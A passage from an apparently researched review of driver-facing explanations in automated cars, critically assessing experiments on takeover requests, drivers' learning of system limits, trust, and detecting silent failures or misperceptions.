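The stationary car made people's reconstructions worse only in the one-second clips, presumably because it kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror. A cause cue that draws attention to the hazard could have a similar effect when time is very short, which fits the earlier prediction that drivers might notice less of everything else.

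Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people needed about seven seconds of video to learn how many cars were around them and where, and up to 20 seconds to learn the cars' relative speeds. Most drivers in simulators begin to steer or brake long before that, so they act with incomplete knowledge of the traffic. A useful explanation would improve the part they need for their next decision.

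### Why feeling aware is not being safe

Researchers in other fields have also found a gap between rated and tested awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies of people such as pilots, drivers and health workers. Its evidence on self-ratings came from just one of those reviews. In that review, some studies found a moderate correlation between SART scores and answers to factual questions, but most found none that was significant. In one study that measured both accuracy and confidence, higher SART scores went with more confident but less accurate answers.

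A driver rating her own situation awareness can't account for things she hasn't noticed. If she missed the lorry behind her, she may sincerely rate her awareness as excellent. The outcome can also bias her rating, because a driver who has just avoided a crash may conclude that she must have understood the situation.

As described earlier, explanations can also raise the SART score by themselves. If a display leads a driver to rate both the quantity and the quality of the information two points higher, her total rises by four points. The significant gap in Colley's experiment was 6.4 points.

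Factual questions are better, but only if researchers use them well. In SAGAT, the freezes should be unpredictable, and researchers should analyse the answers by question or by level of awareness. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected an expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Colley and colleagues asked their questions only once, after the video, and relied largely on the total score. They found no benefit, but this is weaker evidence against one than a null result from a proper SAGAT test would be.

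Even a real gain in awareness may not improve driving much. A meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 measured relationships between awareness and task performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The correlation for a single relationship could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60.

A questionnaire is one step further from performance. Suppose, generously, that rated awareness has a correlation of 0.3 with tested awareness, and that it predicts performance only through tested awareness. Its expected correlation with performance would be

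*0.3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.08*

Ratings would then account for less than 1% of the variation in how well people performed, so better SART scores would be almost no evidence that an explanation had made anyone safer. The same caution applies when drivers say they understand a system better after it has explained a takeover.

These correlations may understate the importance of awareness, because imprecise measures weaken correlations. Moens and colleagues also cite evidence that SAGAT scores predict performance well. And a correlation between people doesn't show what would happen if an explanation made the same person more aware. A driver who learns that there is a lorry behind her might avoid a crash, even if most facts about the scene make no difference to most drivers. To find out, experimenters have to give drivers the explanation when there is a lorry behind them and measure how they brake.

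## Experiments on whether drivers learn what the system cannot do

The car can wait until the driver has dealt with the fog before explaining why she had to take over, so that the explanation doesn't compete with the takeover for her attention. This is too late to help with that takeover, but it may help her recognise the next bank of fog as something the car can't handle. To test this, researchers have to put drivers through several takeovers and then check whether the drivers' beliefs about the system are true.

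### Understanding that nobody checked

Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) ran the best-known experiment on explanations given after a takeover request. Forty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car that requested three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Half of them got an explanation 14 seconds after each request. Most drivers take over within a few seconds, so the explanation probably came too late to affect the takeover.

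People who got explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. They did not trust or accept the system more, and their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks. Trust did not change in the group without explanations.

Matsuo and colleagues point out that Körber's team never checked whether the drivers' understanding was correct. They add that the explanations covered the cause and effect of the request but not the system limit behind it, so they were closer to a cause cue than to a reason explanation. A driver who learned only that roadworks triggered the request could blame yellow lane markings, narrow lanes or traffic cones, and feel equally well informed whichever they blamed.

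Some later papers overstate what the experiment found. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that a 14-second delay can improve situation awareness, but the experiment's reported results concern trust, acceptance and perceived understanding. The experiment also compared a late explanation with no explanation, not with an earlier one, so it couldn't have shown that the delay helped.

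The fall in trust after the roadworks may be an improvement, depending on how much trust the car deserves. Roadworks are common, and a driver who learns that the car cannot handle them may rightly conclude that it is less capable than she had thought.

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University suggest that such dips in trust don't last long. In the first, 16 people experienced a malfunction in which the car gave a signal and stopped at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, but rose to 5.74 after the car's next overtaking manoeuvre.

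In the second experiment, the researchers told some people before the drive that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. Trust in this group fell by only 0.08 points after a malfunction, compared with 0.47 in a group without this preparation. The researchers conclude that explaining malfunctions in advance can prevent this drop in trust. However, the prepared group had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so familiarity may have kept their trust steady. The groups had only 11 or 12 people each, and the researchers tested whether trust fell within each group but not whether the two drops differed. They also didn't test whether drivers could predict what would cause the next malfunction.

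### Fog, bends and a missing request

Matsuo and colleagues did check what drivers had learned. Their 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, had never used automated driving. They rode in a simulated Level 3 car that drove itself at 80 km/h but couldn't handle bends with a radius below 230 metres or fog with visibility below 40 metres.

Everyone first read a manual that gave both limits, with the numbers, among others that never came up, such as icy roads. All three groups had therefore read about the limits before they started. They differed in what the car told them when it reached one, 10 seconds before the automation would switch off:

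- *Bare request:* a voice said "Take over!" twice.
- *Cause cue:* the voice said "Thick fog, take over!" or "Sharp curve, take over!" twice.
- *Cause cue and reason:* drivers heard the same cue, and a further explanation after the takeover. It began five seconds after they switched the automation back on and lasted 10 seconds. It told them that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is below 40 metres, or in bends with a radius below 230 metres.

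Drivers in the third group typically drove for about 35 seconds before switching the automation back on, so they heard the reason about 40 seconds after taking over.

The researchers made it hard to guess what triggered a takeover request by combining fog and a bend in each of the first nine trials. Three trials had thin fog and a sharp bend, and only the bend triggered the request. Three had thick fog and a slight bend, and only the fog triggered it. In the other three, both the fog and the bend were mild and the car made no request. A driver who heard only "Take over!" in thin fog on a sharp bend couldn't tell which had triggered the request without comparing trials. Four simpler trials followed, with only fog or only a bend. Over the 13 learning trials, drivers received eight requests, four triggered by fog and four by bends.

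In the fourteenth trial, the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather without asking the driver to take over. The automation switched off when it reached its limit, and the car hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later unless the driver took over. Afterwards, drivers answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the car could drive itself in each of 13 combinations of visibility and road shape.

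| Group | Median test score (of 13) | Took over before the automation switched off | Average moment of takeover | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 9 | 4 of 15 | 1.0 s after switch-off | 7 |
| Cause cue | 12 | 5 of 15 | 0.3 s after switch-off | 6 |
| Cause cue and reason | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1.4 s before switch-off | 1 |

The paper doesn't report when drivers in each group took over on average, but the differences between groups can be calculated from its statistics. The overall spread of the times and the F value give a standard deviation within groups of about 2.0 seconds, which can be combined with the test statistic for each pair of groups to find the difference between them. Drivers who had heard the reasons took over about 2.4 seconds earlier than those who had heard only the requests. A car at 80 km/h travels 54 metres in that time.

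Drivers who got the full package scored higher on the test (p = .001) and took over earlier (p = .005) than drivers who got only a takeover request. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

There is less evidence that giving the reason helped more than the cue alone. Test scores were significantly higher with the reason (p = .017), but the difference in takeover time was not significant (p = .07). The number of collisions differed significantly across the three groups (p = .044), but Matsuo and colleagues report no test of one group against another. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p values of about .08 for six collisions against one and about .025 for five early takeovers against 12, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The reason probably helped, but this conclusion would have changed if a few drivers had acted differently.

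This experiment is still the most direct evidence on whether explanations improve fault diagnosis. It separated the cause from the reason, made the cause ambiguous, scored drivers' answers against limits the researchers had set, and tested whether drivers would act without being asked.

### What the test scores mean

The correct answer was "no" for eight of the 13 combinations, so someone who believed that the car could not handle fog or bends of any kind would have scored eight. The typical driver in the bare-request group scored only nine, although she had read the exact limits in the manual and had just driven through all 13 conditions.

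A perfect score doesn't show that a driver understood the reason, either. The test sheet labelled the conditions with phrases the car had used in its cues, such as "thick fog" and "sharp curve", and stated whether visibility was above or below 40 metres. A driver who remembered only that thick fog and sharp curves caused problems could answer every question correctly without knowing the thresholds or what the system had difficulty recognising. The test measured whether drivers had learned which conditions trigger a request, but not whether they could apply the reason to something new.

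The drivers who got only the cue had learned the triggers well, with a median score of 12, but only five of the 15 took over before the automation switched off, almost the same as in the bare-request group. They may have known that the bend was too sharp and still waited for the request, because the car had warned them on all eight earlier occasions and a Level 3 driver is entitled to expect a warning.

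Drivers who had heard the reason may have been more willing to act because the messages also repeated the 230-metre limit. They had heard it four times since reading the manual, and road signs showed how sharp each bend was, so they could tell that a 150-metre bend was too sharp for the system. Alternatively, the eight extra messages about the system's limits may have made them warier in general. In either case, the part about recognising lanes and vehicles may have added nothing. An experimenter could test this by giving another group an equally long message that repeated the limit without the reason.

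The final trial was also easy to recognise. Drivers had already met a 150-metre bend in clear weather in the tenth trial and received a request there, so they only had to remember that trial. The researchers didn't test a missing request in fog, where no sign shows drivers how many metres they can see.

Across all 45 drivers, higher test scores went with earlier takeovers (correlation 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.58). This is weak support for the idea that understanding the limits makes drivers act sooner. The groups differed in both scores and takeover times, so the explanations could have improved scores and led to earlier takeovers without one causing the other. The paper doesn't give a correlation within each group, which would be more informative. Drivers also took the test after the missing request, so a driver who had just hit a guardrail may have changed her mind about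 sharp bends before she answered. Matsuo and colleagues warn against reading the correlation as cause and effect.

These results are hard to apply to Level 3 cars, mainly because the drivers had no secondary task. They were free to watch the road, see the bend coming and read the sign. A driver absorbed in a magazine would have seen none of this, so knowing the system's limits can make up for a missing takeover request only if the driver happens to look up. The researchers also don't report how quickly drivers responded to the eight requests that the system did issue, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the cue or the reason speeds up an ordinary takeover.

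The limits were also unusually clear-cut. The researchers took the 230-metre threshold from Japanese road-design rules, where it is the minimum radius for a design speed of 80 km/h, and the 40-metre threshold from earlier research on fog. A system that learned to drive from data may have no such exact limits, and if it doesn't detect that its perception has failed, it can't give the driver the reason.

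*Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (2023), a smaller earlier experiment by the same team, compared the full package with a conventional request and got similar results. Drivers who received the cues and reasons understood the limits better and had fewer collisions. They also rated the limits as easier to understand and reported less hesitation when a request came. Drivers' own reports of their understanding can therefore be accurate, but they are the only evidence of understanding from Körber's experiment.

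### Teaching the limits before the drive

If drivers can learn the limits from a short briefing, the car may not need to explain them at all. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, gave 100 people who had never used automated driving one of five briefings. Itoh (2017), in *Effects of system information on drivers’ behavior in transition*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Each briefing added something to the one before:

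1. The system drives the car on expressways.
2. The driver will have to take over in some situations.
3. This is the message that means "take over".
4. These are some of the situations, such as approaching the exit.
5. These are all the situations that may come up.

Drivers then did a visual search task while the car drove itself, and had 10 seconds to take over after each request. Telling them about typical situations raised the rate of successful takeovers from 55% (11 of 20 drivers) to 95% (19 of 20). The average response time at the first takeover fell from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds when drivers were told what a request is.

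These effects are bigger than those in any of the experiments on the wording of the request, but they were measured against drivers whose briefing hadn't told them that they might ever have to take over. When a symbol started blinking, those drivers had to work out what it meant before they could respond. The reduction of almost two seconds came from explaining the request itself, so it is weak evidence about the value of knowing the system's limits.

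Drivers briefed on typical situations took over better than drivers briefed on all situations, even in critical situations and in ones their briefing had not covered. A few examples may be easier to remember and may be enough to give drivers the general idea.

Itoh also reports another experiment in which a small change in wording affected how quickly drivers responded. Some drivers learned that the system might malfunction, while others learned that they might have to take over. The second group took hold of the wheel more than a second sooner when a failure came. The drivers were supervising a Level 2 system and had no secondary task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to Level 3. But the result fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that drivers did better when they knew what the car could no longer do than when they knew which part had failed. In both cases, drivers did better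 with the message that left them less to work out.

### Reasons or scenes

The research by Zhou's team is also relevant to whether drivers can use an explanation of why the system has a limit. A reason should be more useful than a list of situations because it covers cases nobody has mentioned. A driver who knows that the car needs to see lane lines should be able to work out that snow or worn paint will stop the system from working, while a driver who has learned only about fog may not expect either problem. Itoh's slides give this as the expected result, at least for younger drivers.

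In *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020) divided 96 people into four groups and described the limits of a Level 2 system in one of two ways. The functional description covered what the system couldn't do, such as work without sensing the lane lines, while the scenic description covered what the driver would see, such as deep fog. Both left out some of the situations that followed, including worn markings and heavy snow.

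| Description | Safe interventions | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 88% | 2.3 s |
| Scenic | 95% | 2.0 s |

The differences are modest but favour the scenic description. Itoh's explanation is that ordinary drivers who know only that the car must see the lane lines find it hard to picture when they will need to step in. The drivers' glances and interviews also suggested that some who got the functional description relied too much on the system.

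This seems to conflict with Matsuo and colleagues' finding that drivers did best when they heard a reason. But their message named the scene as well as the function, linking thick fog to difficulty recognising lanes, and drivers heard it right after being in that fog. The two results are compatible if a reason helps mainly when the driver can connect it to something she has seen. "The cameras cannot see the lane markings" would then be a poor explanation by itself, but a better one if the message first mentioned the thick fog.

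When traffic cones stood in the lane and the system gave no alert, many drivers failed to respond properly, whichever kind of briefing they had received. Itoh notes that the briefing had not covered when the system would fail to detect an object.

### Knowing the limits and acting on them

Other experiments have found that drivers can learn a system's limits without making better decisions. *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2019) tested 28 people in a video-based simulator of a partially automated car. One group received information about the car's functions and limits, like that in an owner's manual, and the other received none. According to Matsuo and colleagues, the information did not seem to help people decide correctly whether to take over or rely on the car.

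Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, tested several kinds of training on systems that assist with speed and steering, up to Level 2, in two experiments with 60 people each. Every kind generally improved drivers' answers on a knowledge test, but there was no evidence that any of them made drivers significantly better at switching a system off in situations where it would not work reliably.

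Training that focuses on a system's limits may slow drivers' takeovers. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues compared drivers who had learned about the limits of assistance systems, drivers who had learned about their own responsibility for the driving, and drivers with no training. The drivers trained on limits took over more slowly than both other groups. Those trained on responsibility also took fewer long glances at their secondary task when the road showed no sign of a coming problem.

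A driver who has learned a list of limits may try to match the situation to an item on the list before she acts, though this is only a guess. DeGuzman (2023) argues that real systems have too many limits for drivers to learn and remember. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) found no difference between teaching limits and teaching responsibility in what people knew or in how much they intended to rely on the systems.

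These results only partly apply to Level 3. Reminding drivers that they must watch the road is good training for Level 2 but would be wrong for Level 3. Level 3 drivers could still benefit from knowing the system's limits, for example by not starting a long email when fog is forecast.

Learning the limits changed what drivers did in Matsuo's experiment, but it often didn't in others. It may have helped that Matsuo's drivers had only two limits to learn instead of a long list, and that they had met the final bend before. They also heard each explanation soon after the event it explained, which amounts to feedback. Zhang, Kim and Brennan found that training with feedback produced the largest gains in knowledge, although those gains did not lead to better decisions. The experiments differed in many ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

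### How quickly the knowledge fades

Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki found that the benefit of their briefings "dwindles but does not vanish" as drivers experience more takeover requests. Matsuo and colleagues argue for explanations in the car, citing this finding as evidence that drivers easily forget what they have learned.

The decline may be due to less informed drivers catching up, as well as to forgetting. The benefit is the gap between drivers with more and less information, so it shrinks when the less informed drivers improve. Itoh's slides show that they partly did catch up. Success rates rose with experience in some groups, though less among older drivers. When drivers met the same lane closure a second time, with a vehicle ahead hiding the cause of the request, they managed it well whatever their briefing. Even those who had learned about every situation beforehand had room to improve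 through experience.

The gap also persisted in a later test-track experiment, where well-informed drivers took over successfully more often than less informed ones at each of the nine or ten requests (Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*). But repeated requests in one experiment are a poor test of memory, because a real driver may go for weeks without reaching one of the system's limits.

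*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, over a longer period. In it, 51 people drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks. Beforehand, one group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised one that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred. All three groups' understanding of the system became more accurate after they used it, but drivers tended to forget problems that they had read about and not experienced.

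Drivers tend to forget problems they do not encounter, which is useful when the problem is imaginary but dangerous when it is real and rare. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015) found the same tendency on real roads. Drivers' understanding settled after about five sessions, or three and a half hours of driving, but they tended to forget limits they had not encountered. The researchers recommend that the car remind drivers of its limits from time to time.

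According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026), most people neither seek nor receive formal instruction in partial automation and learn mainly by trial and error. The foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. It concludes that drivers often understand the limits of such systems less well than other aspects of them.

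An explanation after every takeover would help with only part of this problem. It would remind the driver of the limits the car had just reached, which she is already learning from experience. If she buys the car in spring, she may not drive it in heavy snow for eight months, and by then she may have forgotten that the manual listed snow as a limit. The car would have to remind her before the first winter drive, when nothing has gone wrong and she has no particular reason to listen.

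## Experiments on failures the car does not recognise or explains wrongly

A car can explain a takeover only if some part of the system has detected a problem. In the simulator experiments so far, researchers guaranteed this by scripting both the failure and its explanation. But cars increasingly drive with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, and a network can misread the road without giving any sign. The car then makes no takeover request, or explains its behaviour by citing something that isn't there.

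The network's own confidence is a poor alarm. Many networks give a score *s* to each category they know and convert the scores into probabilities with

*pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)*

Suppose a network's scores are 6 for "clear lane", 1 for "stopped vehicle" and 0 for "cyclist". It then assigns a 99% probability to a clear lane, even if the object ahead is an overturned trailer unlike anything in its training. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the known categories, so the trailer has to go into one of them. A car that requested a takeover only when confidence fell below 80% would drive on. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that many driving models give explanations without conveying how uncertain they are.

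### Four kinds of failure

What a car could truthfully explain depends on what it has registered.

| Failure | Example | Possible truthful message | What the message requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | Visibility falls below a minimum that the engineers set | "Fog too thick for the cameras" | A sensor that measures the condition |
| Detected fault | The front camera stops sending images | "Front camera lost, cannot follow the lane" | A self-check that finds the symptom, if not its cause |
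| Silent failure | The system misses a pedestrian and drives on | None about the failure, but a display can show what the system did detect | A driver, or a second sensor, that notices what is missing |
| Confident misperception | The system registers a stopped vehicle on an empty road | "Braking for a stopped vehicle" | A true record of what caused the decision, and a driver who checks it |

A confident misperception is often also a silent failure, because the car detects no problem and so does not ask for help. However, the car's explanation can give the driver something to check. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the example of a car that misreads an altered speed sign and displays "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". A person in the car could recognise the mistake and press the emergency stop. The example is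 an argument rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that the person is looking at the display and knows the real limit.

The speed-limit message is faithful, because it names what caused the car's decision, but it is not accurate, because the limit isn't 85. A message can also be accurate but unfaithful. Suppose a car brakes for a vehicle that doesn't exist, and a separate program detects a real traffic cone and generates the message "Braking for a traffic cone". The message would mislead the driver about why her car braked.

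### Drivers do not recognise a misled car

Attackers can alter a sign or a stretch of road so that driving software misreads it but people still recognise it. In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 US car owners normal and tampered pictures of a stop sign and a road, and asked them to rate how well automated cars would cope on a seven-point scale. Participants expected the software to cope less well than human drivers, but their average ratings of it for the tampered pictures were still above the midpoint. They particularly overestimated how well it would cope with the altered road.

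Each person then watched an 11-second video of simulated driving, which other researchers had made to demonstrate attacks on learned driving software. In one video, the car lost its lane on the altered road, swerved and hit an oncoming truck. In the other, it failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it.

The participants' accounts of what had happened are a rare measure of how well people diagnose a fault when the car gives no explanation. Of the 43 people who saw the crash, 28 blamed the software, but only 19 specified that it had misread the lanes. Several thought that the car had hit ice. Someone who blames ice will expect trouble in icy weather but not where the lane markings are confusing.

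The stop-sign video was harder to diagnose. Of the 57 people who saw it, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that something was wrong with the sign. When the researchers asked what information would help drivers avoid the violation, 25 people seemed not to understand why anyone needed to take over. The overshoot may have been hard to see, and human drivers often do the same.

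Most people who saw the crash (34 of 43) wanted an alert, and 18 wanted an explanation of the error. One suggested a chime with a message that the car couldn't detect part of the road. That would work if the car had detected a fault, but in this attack the software followed a lane that wasn't there and would have needed some other evidence to detect the error. Participants also had to imagine that they were supervising the car, although the survey was meant to be about Level 3. A driver who was reading would have had even less information about what was happening.

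*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving-simulator study at Penn State University. Drivers used Level 3 automation whose reliability varied over time, and different groups faced different attacks, with or without an explanation. In the preliminary results, the benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the type of attack.

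This is plausible, since an explanation should help most when the driver can't see the problem herself. But Li and colleagues give no numbers in their abstract, and testing whether explanations help more against one attack than another takes about four times as many drivers as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. They also don't say how a car misled by an attack could generate a correct explanation. If the researchers supplied the explanation, the experiment can show how much it would help drivers, but not whether a car could provide it.

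### Showing drivers what the car has missed

A car that can't report its failure can still show what it has detected and where it plans to go, and leave the driver to spot the mistake. *From Awareness to Intent* tested this with 48 drivers who supervised a simulated Level 2 car in a city. Each driver met six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car never requested a takeover, but a display overlaid on the road ahead could provide a clue. There were four versions:

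- *No overlay.*
- *Detected objects*, with coloured boxes and labels. During a failure, the hazard had no box.
- *The planned path*, as a green line covering the next three to five seconds. During a failure, the line ran into the hazard.
- *Both* the boxes and the line.

The researchers drove and recorded the routes themselves and added the overlays, without using a learned system. The display therefore always showed the invented failures accurately.

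Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the published summary, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. The display had no significant effect on whether they took over. Lighting and visibility mattered far more, with drivers succeeding less often at night or when something hid the hazard at first.

The researchers still conclude that the displays improve takeovers by improving situation awareness. They base this on a path analysis, which divides each display's effect into a part that goes through drivers' rated awareness and a part that doesn't. The last column adds the two parts. The effects are in the statistical model's units, and positive numbers mean more successful takeovers.

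| Display | Through rated awareness | Not through awareness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Only the effects through awareness were significant. For the planned path, the two parts cancelled out, so drivers felt more aware but did not take over more often.

Even the part that goes through awareness is doubtful. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, and the researchers acknowledge that the outcome could have biased those ratings. If it did, ratings and success would be correlated even if awareness had contributed nothing.

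The experiment does not show that the displays are useless either. Only 12 drivers used each version, and the researchers calculate that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Adding up the two parts for timing suggests that drivers took over roughly 0.3 to 0.45 seconds earlier with the displays. That difference could determine whether a car stops in time, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on. *From Awareness to Intent* also cites an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

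The measure of success was also generous. A takeover counted if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10% before the collision, and the simulator then skipped the rest of the event. A driver who braked a tenth of a second before impact would have counted as successful. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so even an average takeover would leave little room.

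The effect on trust is more worrying, because the overlays raised trust even though the car was about to hit something in every event. Compared with no overlay, the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points and both overlays together raised it by 20.8 points, with ratings ranging from 0 to 91. The path line may have reassured drivers simply by showing that the car had a plan.

Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, but they raised rated awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Adding the line lowered awareness again, perhaps because it cluttered the display. The published results show that drivers were less aware at night. The discussion describes them as more aware, but there is no reason to believe in this "night-time vigilance effect".

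*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that sharing the car's situation awareness with drivers in complex urban traffic made them less likely to switch off the automation unprompted, but didn't delay their response to takeover requests. This is an improvement if drivers had been interrupting a car that was driving well. In a silent failure, however, only a driver who steps in unprompted can prevent a crash, so a display that makes drivers less likely to do so could cause harm.

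These displays also help only drivers who are watching. *From Awareness to Intent* cites an experiment in which drivers with a secondary task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed further from their lane. A Level 3 driver reading a magazine would see neither the pedestrian nor the missing box, just as she would miss the bend in Matsuo's trial without a takeover request.

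### Vague explanations hide mistakes

Detailed explanations expose a car's mistakes, including harmless ones. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested whether passengers would be happier not knowing. Their 39 participants each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. The car was at Level 4, where it needs no human driver within its operating area, and passengers couldn't take over. It gave spoken explanations of three kinds:

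- *Vague:* a cyclist was a "vehicle" and a red light was a "traffic sign", so no mistake could show.
- *Specific and mostly right:* one of the 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van.
- *Specific and half wrong:* 12 of the 24 explanations were wrong, such as one that described a green light as switched off.

The car drove safely on every ride. Afterwards, passengers rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

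| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wished to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, mostly right | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, half wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Specific explanations did no harm when they were mostly right. Passengers felt no safer with vague ones, and their anxiety was almost the same. Half-wrong explanations made passengers significantly more anxious than either of the other versions did. They also made passengers want to take over significantly more than the vague explanations did, but not significantly more than the mostly right ones.

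Omeiza and colleagues made sure that the errors never affected the driving, so the extra anxiety was unnecessary. But a Level 3 driver whose car misidentifies half of what it meets ought to be nervous, and vague explanations would keep her from finding out about the errors. The experiment doesn't show whether nervous people would take over sooner or drive better afterwards, since it measured only how passengers felt, where they looked and their use of a button for signalling that they felt unsafe or confused.

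The researchers produced the explanations using a model trained on driving data, which predicted what the car would do next. If the prediction matched the car's actual behaviour, software turned the factors that most influenced the prediction into a sentence. If it didn't match, the software used fixed rules to write a sentence from the simulator's perfect record of the scene. The researchers then edited the sentences and inserted the errors.

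A car on a real road has no perfect record of the scene to rely on. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because two systems can choose the same action for different reasons. For example, a model may correctly predict that the car will stop but give a red light as the reason, when the car is stopping for the vehicle in front.

### Wrong reasons for good driving

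*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested how wrong explanations affect people when the driving is faultless. The 232 participants watched simulated drives online in which an automated car dealt with situations such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each person saw nine situations, with three versions of each. The explanation was correct in one version ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), gave the wrong reason in another (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), and got both the action and the reason wrong in the third ("Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road"). The researchers wrote all the explanations, and the driving was identical in the three versions.

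| Explanation | Would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37% | 5.16 | 6.38 |
| Wrong reason | 24% | 3.68 | 3.13 |
| Wrong action and reason | 16% | 2.84 | 2.20 |

All the differences were highly significant. People thought less of the car's driving after a wrong explanation, although the driving hadn't changed. The effect is probably exaggerated, because the same people saw all three versions and could compare them. They were also watching attentively and could see the pedestrian clearly, whereas a driver who has just looked up might not notice the error.

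People sometimes disagree about whether an explanation is correct. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), the share of participants who judged an automated car's explanations correct ranged from 60% to 100% across five scenarios.

Whether Kaufman's participants were wrong to lose confidence depends on where the error came from. If the car mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist, it might misjudge how fast a pedestrian will cross next time, so caution is sensible. If the car recognised the pedestrian and a separate program chose the wrong word, the driving is as good as before.

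An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the car misidentifies something in 1% of events, and the explanation always repeats the mistake. Suppose also that the program that writes the explanations makes mistakes of its own in 4% of the remaining events. The chance that a wrong explanation reveals a real misperception is then

*0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04) ≈ 0.20*

Four out of five wrong explanations would be false alarms about the driving. If the program made no mistakes of its own, every wrong explanation would mean that the car had misperceived something, and a driver who noticed one would know to watch the road. An unfaithful explanation deprives her of what may be her only clue to a silent failure.

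### Finding the failure before it happens

People wrote or edited the explanations in the experiments above, but a car on the road would have to generate its own. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a method that looks for likely failures in advance and names them:

1. The software randomly picks many possible control inputs and simulates what would happen after each.
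2. Each simulation yields a description of the resulting situation and an expected reward, which is low if things go badly.
3. A clustering algorithm groups situations with similar rewards.
4. The share of simulations in each group serves as an estimate of its probability. A group that is likely enough and has a low average reward counts as a potential failure.
5. The software searches for the shortest combination of ready-made descriptions that covers the situations in that group, and this becomes the explanation.

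If 300 of 1,000 simulations end with the car off the road, and thick fog and a sharp bend occur together in those 300 and no others, the software would estimate a 30% risk of failure. It could then warn the driver of "thick fog, sharp bend" before handing over control.

The method is weak at the third step because very different failures can have the same reward. For example, the method may group simulations that end in a ditch because of fog with ones that end in a collision with a parked lorry. The shortest accurate label would then be "fog or parked lorry", which doesn't tell the driver what to look for.

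More fundamentally, the simulations can include only what the system has perceived or what its model allows for. If the car has missed the lorry, the lorry is missing from every simulation, so the car detects no problem. The approach therefore suits known limits, and detected faults if the model includes them. It can't explain a silent failure or a confident misperception, because the simulations start from the same mistaken scene.

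Tabrez and colleagues planned two simulator studies but reported no results. In the first, distracted drivers would either hear a generic alarm or be told the object causing the problem, its direction, both in a short phrase, or both in a full sentence. The researchers expected the short phrase to prevent the most crashes. In a later drone experiment by Gundappa's team, people answered no faster with fragments than with full sentences, but the experiment was a poor test of the time a short phrase might save. Tabrez and colleagues' second study would have compared the whole method with an ordinary alarm.

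### Reasons from inside a learned planner

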